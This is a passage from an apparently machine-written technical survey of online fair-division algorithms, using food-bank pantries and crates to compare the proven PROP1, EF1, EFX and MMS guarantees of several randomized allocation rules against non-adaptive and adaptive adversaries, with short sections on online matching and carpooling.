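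Uniform random allocation does much better when every good is small relative to each agent's share. Choo and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each agent's bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times her share if that share is at least 8·ln(n/δ)/(3ε²) times her highest value for a single good. For n = 100 agents, δ = 1% and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires each agent's share to be worth about 2,500 times as much as her most valuable good.

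### When few agents want the same good

The Like rule gives each good to a random agent among those who want it, so it does better when agents want different goods. Let κ be the largest number of agents who want any one good. Neoh and Teh proved that the largest fraction of her proportional share that Like can guarantee each agent is of order n/(κ·log(n/δ)), up to a maximum of 1.

For example, divide 100 agents into two groups of 50, and give each group its own 228 goods that nobody outside the group wants. Each agent gets none of the goods she wants with probability 0.98²²⁸, again about 1%. But her proportional share is now only 2.28 goods, so if she gets nothing, adding one good brings her to 0.44 of it, twice as much as before. If at most three of the 100 agents want any one good, Neoh and Teh's estimate implies that Like achieves exact PROP1 in at least 99.9% of runs.

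Uniform random allocation does not benefit from such differences. Suppose that for each of the 100 agents there are 460 goods that only she wants. Like gives her all of them, while uniform random allocation gives her each one with probability 1/100. About one agent still gets none of the goods she wants, and her factor is again 0.22.

However, Like can produce more envy than uniform random allocation. Suppose there are 10,000 crates and only two of the 100 pantries, Ana and Bea, want them. Like assigns each crate to one of the two by a coin flip, which again leads to envy of about 80. Uniform random allocation spreads the crates over all 100 pantries, so Ana gets only about 100, but the highest envy is typically about 30.

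### Remembering who has missed out

Both rules ignore the past, so they can't compensate an agent who has been unlucky. Deficit Allocation, by Cohen and colleagues, does this as follows:

1. It sorts each agent's values into scales, each covering a factor of two: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Each agent has a separate deficit at every scale, starting at 0.
2. When a good arrives, it finds the deficit y of each agent who wants the good, at the scale of her own value for it. It gives the good to one of these agents with probability proportional to w(y) = e^(((4/3)^y − 1)/3).
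3. It divides one unit equally among these agents' deficits, adding 1/5 to each if five agents want the good. It then subtracts 6 from the recipient's deficit, stopping at 0.

With a single deficit per agent, a few cheap goods could cancel out the loss of a very valuable one. Separate scales prevent this.

Suppose Ana and Bea both want a series of crates, all at the same scale. If Bea gets the first crate, Ana's deficit rises to 0.5 and her chance of getting the second is 51%. If Bea gets the first ten, Ana's deficit is 5 and her chance of getting the next is 74%. After twenty losses in a row, her chance is 99.6%.

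These steep weights make large deficits extremely rare. On any fixed list, the probability that a given deficit ends at y or more is at most e^(−((4/3)^y − 1)):

| Deficit | Weight | Probability of ending at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | At most 4% |
| 10 | 267 | At most 1 in 19 million |
| 15 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | At most about 10⁻³² |

The bound is doubly exponential, because y appears in an exponent within an exponent. A deficit that occurs with probability δ/n is therefore at most of order log log(n/δ). Cohen and colleagues compare this to a classic result about throwing n balls into n bins. If each ball goes into the emptier of two randomly chosen bins, the fullest bin holds about log log n balls, compared with nearly log n when each ball goes into a single random bin.

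To turn small deficits into a fairness guarantee, let μ be the value Ana would get if the algorithm could split every good equally among the agents who want it. This value is at least her proportional share. At each scale, her deficit rises by her fraction of every good and falls by at most 6 for each good she receives. Her fractions at that scale therefore add up to at most six times the number of goods she receives there, plus her final deficit. Values within a scale differ by up to a factor of two, so the factor of six becomes twelve when the proof converts the number of goods into value.

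The proof also has to add up the final deficits at all scales, and there may be very many of them. But a unit of deficit is worth half as much at each lower scale, so the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … keeps the total under control. With probability at least 1 − δ, every agent has

μ ≤ 12 · (value of her bundle) + 4B · (her highest value for a good),

where B is the logarithm of 1 + 2·ln(2n/δ) to base 4/3. Her highest value is no more than her bundle plus her best missed good, so the PROP1 factor is at least 1/(12 + 4B), which is of order 1/log log(n/δ). If at most κ agents want any one good, the guarantee improves by a factor of n/κ, up to 1. The algorithm doesn't need to know κ, δ or the number of goods.

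Deficit Allocation's proven factor is low for realistic numbers of agents. With 100 agents and δ = 1%, it is 0.018, compared with 0.078 for uniform random allocation. Deficit Allocation has the better proven guarantee only when n/δ is above roughly 10³³. The weights barely matter on the list of 460 identical goods, because nobody's deficit can exceed 4.6, and the weight at that deficit is only 2.5.

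The problem is hard partly because every agent must do well in the same run. If up to a tenth of the agents may fall short, the proof gives each of the others about 0.022 of her proportional share, however many agents there are. For 100 agents, this holds with probability at least 99.9%.

### Why the algorithm needs to know the values

An algorithm that knows only who wants each good can leave an agent with very little, even if it keeps track of who has received what. Suppose 700 crates arrive for 100 pantries, and a coin flip decides whether each crate is worth 1 or 0.001 to each pantry. Every pantry wants every crate, so an algorithm that ignores the size of the values can't tell the good crates from the poor ones. Even if it gives each pantry seven crates, each pantry has a 1 in 128 chance of getting only poor ones.

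In 54% of runs, this happens to at least one of the 100 pantries. Such a pantry values all the crates together at about 350, so its share is about 3.5, but its bundle plus one good crate is worth only about 1. Cohen and colleagues use lists like this to prove that, for a wide range of δ, no algorithm that ignores the size of the values can improve on order 1/log(n/δ).

### Where the proof needs a fixed list

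The bound on deficits relies on the adversary not seeing the allocation. Agents compete for the same goods, so one agent's chances depend on everyone else's deficits. Cohen and colleagues therefore bound the probability that all the deficits in any given group are large at once. They go through the goods one at a time, subtracting what the latest good added to each deficit and applying the bound from the previous step. This works only if each good adds the same amounts to the same deficits in every run.

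An adaptive adversary can instead keep targeting the pantries that have lost every crate so far. Suppose there are 2²⁰ pantries, or about a million, and each crate is worth 1 to two of them and nothing to the rest. The adversary pairs up the pantries and sends one crate for each pair, then repeats this with the losers until one pantry is left. The two pantries in a pair always have equal deficits, so each has an even chance of getting the crate. After 20 rounds, the remaining pantry has lost every time and has a deficit of 10. This happens in every run, whereas on any fixed list of such crates, the chance that any pantry ends with such a deficit is below 6%.

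The unlucky pantry still satisfies PROP1 because its proportional share of 20 crates is tiny. But the tournament violates the bound that the proof depends on.

### One win in every k visits

Chen and Long's algorithm, Ordered Scale Quota, replaces deficits with quotas. When a good arrives, the algorithm goes through the agents in a fixed order:

1. It considers agent j with probability k/(n + k − j), where k is a fixed whole number, and otherwise moves on to the next agent.
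2. If it considers her, it counts the good as a visit at the scale of her value for it. Exactly one of every k visits at a scale wins, and the algorithm draws the winning position at random when each group of k begins. She gets the good if this visit wins.
3. If nobody wins the good, the algorithm gives it to an agent drawn uniformly at random.

With two pantries and k = 2, the algorithm considers Ana for two-thirds of the goods and gives her half of those. It considers Bea for all the goods Ana doesn't win and gives her half of those. Ana and Bea therefore each win any given good with probability 1/3, and the algorithm assigns the remaining third by coin flip. In general, each good goes to each agent with probability 1/n, so the algorithm is envy-free and proportional ex ante.

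Deficit Allocation doesn't have this property. Suppose Ana and Bea both value the first good at 1, but Ana values the second at 1 and Bea values it at 100. If Ana loses the first good, her deficit gives her a 51% chance of the second. Bea has no deficit at the higher scale, even if she lost the first good. Bea's overall chance of getting the second good is therefore slightly below one half, and her expected value is 49.9, below her proportional share of 50.5.

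The proof for Ordered Scale Quota compares Ana's bundle with S, the total value to her of all the goods that visited her, including those she didn't win. Its scales each cover a factor of q = (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. In every possible run,

S ≤ (1 + q(k − 1)) · (value of her bundle + her best missed good).

In a group where Ana has won a good worth w, each of the other k − 1 goods is worth less than qw. A group where she hasn't won a good yet is unfinished, and each scale has at most one unfinished group. Because values fall geometrically from one scale to the next, the goods she missed in all the unfinished groups where she has won nothing are together worth at most q(k − 1) times her best missed good. The one good she may add under PROP1 therefore makes up for all of these groups.

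The choice of q balances two losses. If the scales are wider, Ana might win the worst good in a group whose other goods are much better, but if they are narrower, more of the unfinished groups contain goods of similar value. The two losses are equal when q² − 3q + 1 = 0.

The rest of the proof shows that S is unlikely to fall far below its average. Each good visits Ana with probability k/(n + k − 1), so if n is much larger than k, S averages nearly k times her proportional share. Many more goods contribute to S than to the value of a uniformly random bundle, so chance affects S proportionally less. Chen and Long bound the average of e^(−sS/ν), where s > 0 and ν is Ana's highest value for any good. They work backwards through the agents who come before Ana and show that S is no more likely to be very low than if each good visited her independently. The bound requires a fixed list because a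 good's value to Ana must not depend on who won earlier goods.

On the list of 460 identical goods for 100 agents, with k = 22, about 84 goods visit each agent on average. An agent is sure to win at least two goods if 44 or more visit her. The bound shows that all 100 agents get at least 44 visits in more than 99.9% of runs, and in those runs the allocation is at least 0.65-PROP1. Uniform random allocation leaves at least one agent with nothing in 64% of runs.

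For the general theorem, Chen and Long set k to (ln n)², rounded up. On every fixed list and for every δ, the PROP1 factor is then at least

η / (q + ln(n/δ)/(ln n)^(3/2))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where η approaches 1 as n grows. If δ = n^(−c) for some fixed c, the second term in the denominator shrinks to zero and the factor approaches 1/q = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The expected factor has the same limit. Convergence is slow. With δ = 1%, the calculation behind the theorem gives 0.19 for 100 agents and 0.30 for a million.

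Chen and Long used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to generate and refine the proofs. An earlier version of their paper had a different algorithm, with a guarantee of order √(log n)/log(n/δ). Cohen and colleagues compare their own result with that version. Their main open question is whether a constant expected factor is possible, and Ordered Scale Quota shows that it is.

### Which algorithm is better at which failure probability

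The table gives the PROP1 factors that the proofs guarantee for 100 agents when any number of them may want the same good. Actual performance could be much better.

| Failure probability δ | Uniform random allocation | Deficit Allocation | Ordered Scale Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

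Once δ is extremely small, the guarantee for Ordered Scale Quota falls in proportion to 1/log(1/δ), while the guarantee for Deficit Allocation falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/log log(1/δ). For 100 agents, the two guarantees are equal when δ is around 10⁻³²⁰. A food bank would never need δ to be that small, so Ordered Scale Quota has the better guarantee in practice.

Deficit Allocation can be preferable when tastes differ, because it never gives a good to someone who doesn't want it if someone else does. If only one agent wants each good, Deficit Allocation gives every agent everything she wants. Ordered Scale Quota gives her each of those goods with probability 1/n, so on average she gets exactly her proportional share.

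### Getting close to the full share

The target is easier to reach if each agent can add k goods to her bundle instead of one. Cohen and colleagues show that Deficit Allocation then achieves a PROPk factor of at least 1/(12 + 4B/k) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 agents and δ = 1%, this bound rises from 0.018 with one added good to 0.06 with ten. The bound can't exceed 1/12 because of the factor of two within each scale and the six units that the algorithm subtracts for each good received.

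A refined version of the algorithm reduces both losses. For a chosen ε, it uses scales that each cover a factor of only 1 + ε/2, and subtracts 1 + ε/2 instead of 6. It also splits each deficit into about 8/ε copies, so that each arriving good adds very little to any one of them. On every fixed list, with probability at least 1 − δ, each agent's bundle is then worth at least

(1 − ε) · μ − C · log log(n/δ) · (her highest value for a good),

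where C depends only on ε. The algorithm therefore achieves (1 − ε)-PROPk for some k of order log log(n/δ). If every good is small enough compared with her share, she gets 1 − ε times her full share without adding anything.

In theory, this small-goods condition is weaker than the one for uniform random allocation, which has log(n/δ) in place of log log(n/δ). But the constants in the proof are very large. For ε = 0.1, an agent's share must be worth about 80 billion · log log(n/δ) times her best good, compared with 267 · ln(n/δ) times for uniform random allocation, so the refined algorithm's condition is weaker only when δ has about three billion zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues did not try to optimize the dependence on ε.

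### What is known to be the best possible

Cohen and colleagues prove that order 1/log log(n/δ) is the best possible when the target is μ, for at least eight agents and δ between n·2^(−2n) and 1/2. This can be shown with a non-adaptive adversary that guesses the results of the losers' tournament. With eight pantries, the tournament takes seven crates: four in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. For each pair, the adversary guesses at random which pantry loses and sends it to the next round. All seven guesses are right with probability 1/128, whatever the algorithm does.

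If the adversary's guesses are all correct, the last pantry has missed all three crates it wanted. Its μ is 1.5, half a crate for each of the three, but it can add only one crate, so it reaches two-thirds of μ. With r rounds, the fraction is 2/r and the adversary needs 2^r − 1 correct guesses. The number of rounds the adversary can complete with probability δ is therefore on the order of log log(1/δ).

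This doesn't limit PROP1. The last of the eight pantries values three crates in total, so its proportional share is 3/8 of a crate, and adding one crate more than covers it. Every allocation in Cohen and colleagues' construction satisfies PROP1. When δ = n^(−c), Ordered Scale Quota achieves a constant PROP1 factor, while the best possible fraction of μ shrinks as n grows.

For a fixed number of agents, though, the PROP1 factor must approach zero as δ does. A non-adaptive adversary can follow Du and Sun's adaptive strategy by guessing who will receive each item. If the guesses are all correct, this strategy keeps the factor below 4n · log log T / log T for large T. That happens with probability at least n^(−T), so T can be about log(1/δ)/log n. So with n fixed, no algorithm can guarantee a factor above order log log log(1/δ) / log log(1/δ). Deficit Allocation comes within a factor of log log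 log(1/δ) of this limit, ignoring constants.

Chen and Long leave open whether an algorithm can guarantee more than 38% for large n at ordinary failure probabilities. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can match Deficit Allocation's guarantee for every δ and still be exactly proportional ex ante.

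## Which fairness criteria stay out of reach even when the input is fixed in advance?

Even against a non-adaptive adversary, no algorithm can reliably achieve EF1, EFX or MMS, or even a small fixed fraction of any of them. For every algorithm and every fraction above zero, some fixed list of goods makes the algorithm fall short in a large share of its runs. The table shows upper limits, proved by Chen and Long and by Cohen and colleagues, on the success probability that an algorithm can guarantee, however small the fraction.

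| Criterion | Two agents | Ten agents | A million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1 | 75% | 55% | 0.2% |
| EFX, with one more good than agents | 50% | 1 in 3.6 million | Effectively 0 |
| EFX, with any number of goods | Arbitrarily close to 0 | Arbitrarily close to 0 | Arbitrarily close to 0 |
| MMS | 75% | 75% | 75% |

### Three goods and two pantries

The 75% limits for two agents come from a strategy that Zhou and colleagues devised for an adaptive adversary. The first good is worth 1 to both pantries. Suppose Ana gets it. The second is then worth 100 to Ana and 0.01 to Bea. If Ana gets that too, the adversary stops, and Bea has nothing. If Bea gets it, the adversary sends a third good worth 100 to Ana and 1 to Bea, and both pantries need it:

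- If Ana gets the third good, Bea holds 0.01 and values Ana's bundle at 1 even after removing a good.
- If Bea gets it, Ana holds 1 and values Bea's bundle at 100 after removing a good.

Either way, the allocation is only 0.01-EF1.

A non-adaptive adversary has to guess. It flips one coin to decide which pantry values the second good at 100, and another to decide whether the third good arrives. This gives four possible lists. Suppose a deterministic algorithm gives the first good to Ana and makes the best choice for the third. If Bea values the second good at 100, she should get it, because she has nothing yet. If Ana does, the algorithm has to gamble:

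| Who values the second good at 100 | Who gets it | Result if the list ends | Result if the third good arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | Bea | EF1 | EF1 |
| Ana | Bea | EF1 | 0.01-EF1 |
| Ana | Ana | 0-EF1 | EF1 |

The algorithm therefore succeeds on at most three of the four lists. By Yao's principle, every randomized algorithm has a list on which it succeeds with probability at most 3/4. Replacing 100 with a larger number gives the same limit for any smaller fraction. Knowing the number of goods in advance wouldn't help, because the adversary could send a worthless third good instead of stopping.

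These four lists can't prove a lower limit, because one algorithm succeeds with probability exactly 3/4 on each of them. The algorithm flips a coin for the first good. If the loser values the second good at 100, the loser gets it. Otherwise, the algorithm flips another coin.

The same lists give the same limit for the maximin share (MMS). If the algorithm gives Bea the second good and the third good then arrives, Ana's maximin share is 100 and Bea's is 1. Whichever pantry does not get the third good ends up with 1% of its maximin share.

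### Why PROP1 is easier

Every outcome in the table above satisfies PROP1 exactly. For example, when Bea holds only the good worth 0.01 and Ana gets the other two, Bea values all three goods at 2.01 in total, so her proportional share is 1.005. Adding one of Ana's goods brings her to 1.01.

The third good raises Bea's proportional share by 0.5 no matter who receives it, but her envy depends on who does. Giving it to Ana keeps Ana from envying Bea but makes Ana's bundle more attractive to Bea. EF1 compares each agent with whoever has the most attractive bundle, so giving a good to one agent can make EF1 harder to satisfy for another.

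An allocation can satisfy PROP1 and still have an EF1 factor of 0. Suppose 100 identical crates go to 100 pantries, where one pantry gets two crates, another gets none, and the rest get one each. Each pantry's proportional share is one crate, so adding one crate to the empty pantry's bundle satisfies PROP1. But removing one crate from the largest bundle still leaves one, while the empty pantry has none, so the EF1 factor is 0.

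MMS doesn't depend on what other agents receive, so it fails for a different reason. When the third good arrives, Bea's maximin share rises from 0.01 to 1, and her bundle must meet that share without adding a good she missed.

### EF1 with many agents

Chen and Long extend the two-pantry example to n agents. The adversary first sends n − 1 goods worth 1 to everyone. If two of them go to the same agent, at least two agents have nothing, and the algorithm fails whenever the list ends after the next good. Otherwise, exactly one agent has nothing. The next good is worth a large amount to a randomly chosen target and very little to everyone else. With probability 1/n, the target is the agent with nothing, and the algorithm may succeed whether or not another good follows. In all other cases, it can succeed for only one of the two endings. Its success probability is therefore at most

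1/n + (1/2)(1 − 1/n) = (n + 1)/(2n).

This limit never falls below one half, because the algorithm faces only one gamble. Cohen and colleagues combine many gambles in one list and show that the success probability can shrink exponentially as n grows. With a million agents, their adversary secretly chooses 7,808 targets and places everyone else in one of 976 groups, all at random. It then sends three kinds of goods:

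1. **Ordinary goods.** There are 992,192 of these, each worth 1 to everyone.
2. **Targeted goods.** There is one for each target, worth a large amount K to that target and almost nothing to everyone else.
3. **Late goods.** There is one for each group, and a coin flip decides in advance whether it is valuable. A valuable one is worth K to every target, 1 to each member of its group and almost nothing to everyone else. The rest are worth almost nothing to anyone.

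The algorithm can succeed only if it gives each ordinary good to a different agent. If one agent got two, every non-target agent without one would need a valuable late good, but there would be more than 7,600 such agents and at most 976 valuable late goods.

This leaves 7,808 agents without an ordinary good. Almost all of them are non-targets, since fewer than 1% of all agents are targets. The outcome then depends on who gets the targeted goods.

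If at least 61 non-targets still have nothing after the targeted goods, each of them must receive the late good for her own group, and that good must be valuable. At that point, the algorithm can't know the groups or the coin flips. The probability that all the necessary coin flips come out right is at most 2⁻⁶¹.

If fewer than 61 non-targets have nothing, most targeted goods have gone to agents who lacked an ordinary good. Most targets have therefore missed the good meant for them and hold only an ordinary one. The algorithm now has few safe places for the valuable late goods:

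- If one goes to an agent with an ordinary good, members of its group who have only a targeted good see two goods worth 1 in that agent's bundle. Their own goods are worth almost nothing to them.
- If it goes to an agent with a targeted good, the target who missed that good sees two goods worth K in the bundle, while her own is worth about 1.

There are a few exceptions, such as when that target also gets a valuable late good. Even with these exceptions, the algorithm can safely place fewer than 427 valuable late goods, and on average there are 488. The algorithm succeeds with probability at most 0.2%, including the small chance that the random groups or targets are unusually favourable.

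In general, if there are q groups and at least 1,024q agents, the limit is 4e^(−q/128). It doesn't depend on the required fraction α, because the adversary can set K to 4/α and reduce the smallest values further. The constants are weak, however, and this limit improves on Chen and Long's only when there are more than about 280,000 agents.

PROP1 is easy to approximate on these lists. Giving each of the first million goods to a different agent leaves only 976 goods. Every agent then has at least one good and misses at most 1,000,975, each worth no more to her than the best good she misses. So the allocation is at least 0.999-PROP1.

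### EFX fails with one extra good

If there are at most n goods, giving them to different agents achieves exact EFX. With one more good, Cohen and colleagues show that the best success probability an algorithm can guarantee is at most 1/n!. For three pantries and exact EFX, their construction uses these values, rescaled to whole numbers:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
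| First pantry | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second pantry | 4 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Third pantry | 4 | 32 | 256 | 256 |

The adversary assigns Ana, Bea and Cal to the three rows at random. A pantry with nothing would envy any bundle of two goods even if one were removed, so every pantry needs at least one good. One pantry must therefore get two goods and the others one each.

Good 1 has to go to the first pantry. Suppose the second pantry gets it instead. The first pantry can then get at most two later goods, worth 2 in total. If good 1 shared a bundle with another good, the first pantry would still value that bundle at 4 after removing the other good, so the second pantry can get nothing else. But some other bundle must contain two later goods. Whichever one the second pantry removes, the other is worth at least 8 to it, twice the value of its own bundle. Giving good 1 to the third pantry causes the same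 problem.

A similar argument shows that good 2 has to go to the second pantry. When good 1 arrives, all three pantries look the same, so the algorithm picks the right one with probability at most 1/3. Good 2 reveals which pantry was first, but the other two still look the same, so the next guess is right with probability at most 1/2. The algorithm therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/6. For n agents, the bound is 1/n!.

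Random guessing comes fairly close to this limit. An algorithm can choose an allocation in advance, uniformly at random from those that give one agent two goods and every other agent one. This achieves exact EFX with probability at least 2/((n + 1) · n!), which is 1/12 for three pantries.

An algorithm that knew each agent's highest value could work out the order in this example, but Cohen and colleagues have another construction for that case, which limits the success probability to about 10% for ten agents and 0.05% for twenty. With the same information, a deterministic algorithm by Neoh and Teh always achieves 19/30-PROP1.

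If the adversary can send any number of goods, it can make the algorithm's success probability arbitrarily small, even for two pantries that agree on every value. In Chen and Long's construction, each good is worth at least 100 times all the earlier ones combined, and the adversary stops after a random number of goods between 1 and 200. If the last good goes to a pantry that already has something, removing an older good from that bundle still leaves the newest one, which is worth at least 100 times everything the other pantry holds. The algorithm can therefore achieve more than 0.01-EFX only if the last good goes to a pantry that had nothing, which can happen at no more than two of the 200 stopping points. This limits its success probability to at most 1%, and a longer range of stopping points lowers it further.

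EF1 is easy to achieve when agents agree on the value of every good. Neoh and colleagues note that the algorithm can always give the next good to the agent with the least valuable bundle. Just before an agent received her last good, nobody had a less valuable bundle, so nobody envies her bundle once that good is removed.

### MMS with many agents

For MMS, Cohen and colleagues extend the two-pantry construction to any number of agents. With ten pantries, the adversary first sends five goods worth 1 to every pantry. It then sends five goods worth a large amount to one randomly chosen pantry, the target, and a little to the others. The last five goods are either all worthless, or worth a large amount to the target and 1 to the others.

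If the last five goods are worthless, every pantry needs one of the first ten. The algorithm can prepare for this by giving the first five goods to different pantries and the second five goods to the other pantries. But the target has a 50% chance of being among the first five recipients, in which case it holds only a good worth 1. If the last five goods are then valuable, the target and the five pantries that received the second five goods each need one. There are only five goods for these six pantries, so one of them falls far below its maximin share.

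The algorithm can avoid this by allocating the second set differently, but then it fails if the last goods are worthless. In half of all cases, it can therefore succeed for only one of the two endings, which limits its overall success probability to 75%. For n agents, the general limit is

1 − ⌊n/2⌋/(2n),

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. This is 3/4 for every even n and at most 5/6 for odd n.

Unlike the EF1 limit, the MMS limit doesn't approach zero as n grows. Cohen and colleagues note that an older result on machine scheduling limits the expected MMS factor to order 1/√n. That result alone would allow an algorithm to achieve a very small fraction of the MMS in almost every run, but the new MMS limit rules this out.

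When all goods are small enough, an algorithm can give each agent 90% of her proportional share. This also achieves 0.9-MMS, because an agent's maximin share is never larger than her proportional share.

### Removing more goods

Envy-freeness becomes much easier to approximate if agents can ignore more than one good. Cohen and colleagues prove that, on any fixed list, the Like rule achieves (1 − ε)-EFk with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

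k ≥ (2/ε) · ln(n(n − 1)/δ).

The formula comes from the counting argument described earlier, with a union bound over all n(n − 1) comparisons between agents.

For ten pantries, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the formula gives k = 37. In at least 99% of runs, every pantry values its own bundle at least half as much as any other bundle with its 37 best goods removed. This number doesn't depend on how many goods arrive or how much they are worth. Raising the fraction from 50% to 90% requires 183 removals. The guarantee is useful only for fairly long lists of goods, because a bundle of 37 or fewer is empty after the removals and can't cause envy.

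Uniform random allocation has the same guarantee. Neither rule can provide it against an adaptive adversary.

The logarithm is unavoidable for the Like rule. Suppose the agents are divided into pairs, and each pair has its own goods that nobody else wants. Like flips a separate coin for each good, so adding pairs makes it more likely that, in at least one pair, one agent gets far more than the other. An algorithm with memory can do much better on such lists. Balanced Like, the other rule in the 2015 food-bank paper, gives each good to the agent with the fewest goods so far among those who want it, and achieves exact EF1 when all values are 0 or 1. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether memory can also reduce the number of removals for general values.

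The EFk guarantee doesn't contradict the limits on EF1. The lists used to prove those limits contain fewer than 2n goods, so an algorithm can give each agent at most two. Removing two goods then empties any bundle, so the allocation is exactly EF2.

### Small envy does not imply EF1

The algorithms that keep envy to order √(log T) are also consistent with the EF1 limits, because their envy bound applies to a difference between values on a fixed scale, while α-EF1 uses a ratio. In the two-pantry example, dividing all values by 100 puts them between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana gets the first and third goods and Bea gets the second. Bea values her own bundle at 0.0001 and Ana's at 0.02, so her envy is only about 0.02. But she still values her own bundle at 1% of what remains of Ana's after one good is removed.

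A small difference doesn't guarantee EFk either. An agent who places little value on each good can receive nothing and still have little envy. If another agent holds 2,000 such goods, removing 37 of them leaves 1,963, which the first agent still prefers to nothing.

Conversely, an allocation can be 0.5-EF37 and still produce a lot of envy. If Ana values her own bundle at 5,000 and Bea's at 10,000, the allocation meets the requirement for Ana, but her envy is 5,000. The Like rule usually does much better. With two pantries and 10,000 identical crates, its typical envy is about 80, so the pantry that receives less gets about 98% as much as the other.

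## Does the same gap appear in other online allocation problems?

A similar gap between the two adversaries appears in matching and carpooling. The gap almost disappears when the goal is to help the worst-off agent, and it depends on the benchmark in learning under a budget.

| Problem | Measure | Non-adaptive adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Share of the largest possible number of matches | About 63% | 50% |
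| Carpooling | Largest imbalance in driving after T rides | Order (log T)^(1/3) | Order T^(1/3), in a large enough group |
| Max-min allocation | Share of the best possible value for the worst-off of n agents, when that value is large | 1/n | 1/n |
| Learning under a budget | Factor by which the algorithm falls short of the best fixed strategy | Order log T | Depends on how the benchmark treats the adversary's reactions |

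### Matching

Suppose a food bank stocks different crates. Pantries arrive one at a time, and each can take one crate that it wants. The food bank tries to hand out as many crates as possible. This is online bipartite matching, which Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani introduced in 1990.

The gap appears even when a food bank has only two crates, one of rice and one of milk. Ana arrives first and would take either. Bea arrives second and wants only one. An adversary that sees which crate Ana got can make Bea want that one, so the food bank hands out one crate when it could have handed out two. If the adversary has to fix Bea's wish in advance, the food bank can choose Ana's crate by coin flip, which leaves the crate Bea wants half the time. The food bank then hands out 1.5 crates on average, or 3/4 of the optimum. *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (2024) uses the same example to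 show why the online problem is hard.

An adaptive adversary can repeat this trick with new crates and new pantries, so no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2. A greedy algorithm, which never turns away a pantry that wants an available crate, always achieves 1/2, as Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Economic-Based Analysis of RANKING for Online Bipartite Matching*. If a pantry that the best matching pairs with a crate gets nothing, another pantry must already have taken that crate. Each pair in the best matching therefore includes a served pantry or a used crate, and each crate handed out can account for at most two pairs.

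Longer fixed lists can push the fraction below 3/4. Suppose there are 100 crates and 100 pantries. The first pantry would accept any crate, and each later pantry would accept all but one of the crates acceptable to the previous pantry. If the food bank knew which crate would drop out next, it could give that one away each time and serve everyone. But if the crates drop out in random order, no algorithm can hand out more than 63.5 on average. As the number of crates and pantries grows, the fraction approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

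Ranking, an algorithm by Karp and colleagues, guarantees this fraction on every fixed list. It puts the crates in a random order at the start and gives each pantry the first available crate in that order that it wants. Eden and colleagues prove the guarantee by treating the order as a set of prices. Each crate has the price e^(w−1), where w is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each crate, and each pantry takes the lowest-priced available crate it wants. When a pantry takes a crate, the proof credits the crate with its price and the pantry with 1 minus that price.

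Now suppose the best matching gives the rice to Ana. Run the algorithm without the rice, and let p be the price of the crate Ana gets, or 1 if she gets nothing. Putting the rice back has two effects:

1. Ana has at least as many crates to choose from when she arrives, so her credit is at least 1 − p.
2. If the rice costs less than p, either Ana takes it or someone has taken it before her. Averaged over its random price, the rice therefore earns at least p − 1/e.

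The rice and its pantry in the best matching together earn at least 1 − 1/e on average, as does every other pair in that matching. The argument varies the price of the rice while the arriving pantries stay the same. In *Towards a Practical, Budget-Oblivious Algorithm for the Adwords Problem under Small Bids* (2021), the adversary likewise fixes the order of arrival before the algorithm draws the prices. An adaptive adversary could send different pantries after seeing who took the rice.

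If the food bank could split crates, it would achieve 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, against both adversaries. In the small example, it would give Ana half of the rice and half of the milk. Bea could then get half a crate of whichever food she wanted, for a total of 1.5 crates. In general, the food bank can avoid coin flips by giving out fractions equal to Ranking's probabilities, as with the divisible goods discussed earlier. *Tighter bounds for online bipartite matching* (2018) notes that Ranking, which hands out whole crates, is asymptotically optimal in the fractional problem too. The drop from 63% to 50% against an adaptive adversary therefore comes entirely from rounding to whole crates. A non-adaptive adversary can't exploit the rounding because it doesn't know which crates have gone.

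### Carpooling

In the carpool problem, which Fagin and Williams introduced in 1983, two members of a group share a ride each day and an algorithm decides who drives. A person's imbalance is the number of times she has driven minus the number of times she has been a passenger. (Larger carpools are equivalent to pairs up to a factor of 2.)

Suppose Ana shares a ride with Bea, and Cal shares one with Dee. An adaptive adversary can then pair the two people who drove, so one of them has to drive again and reaches an imbalance of 2. A non-adaptive adversary might schedule Ana with Cal. If coin flips decided who drove the first two rides, Ana and Cal have the same record only half the time. Otherwise, the one who hasn't driven yet can drive, which brings both back to 0.

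Ajtai and colleagues extended the adaptive strategy to larger groups in *Fairness in Scheduling* (1998). The adversary always pairs two people with the same imbalance d. One moves to d + 1 and the other to d − 1, so each ride raises the sum of everyone's squared imbalances by 2. With 200 people, such a pair exists as long as every imbalance is between −99 and 99, because there are only 199 possible values. If everyone stayed in that range for a million rides, the sum would reach 2,000,000, but the largest sum possible within the range is 200 × 99², or 1,960,200. Someone must have reached an imbalance of 100 or −100 by then. In general, the adversary can force an imbalance of order T^(1/3) over T rides if the group is large enough.

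The natural greedy rule lets the person with the lower imbalance drive. For almost three decades, the best known bound for it was of order √T for T rides. *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* (Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) improved this to min{4T^(1/3), n} for n people, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. For 200 people and a million rides, the best deterministic guarantee is therefore between 100 and 200.

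The bound is lower than the √T bound for envy because one person can't build up a large imbalance alone. Under the greedy rule, someone with an imbalance of 50 drives again only if her partner's is at least 50. Bansal and colleagues prove that if anyone reaches an imbalance of D, then at some point about D/2 people had an average imbalance of at least D/2, so the squared imbalances added up to at least a constant times D³. Each ride adds at most 2 to this sum, so D is at most of order T^(1/3). In Spencer's vector game, the imbalance doesn't have to spread in this way, and the adversary can reach √T.

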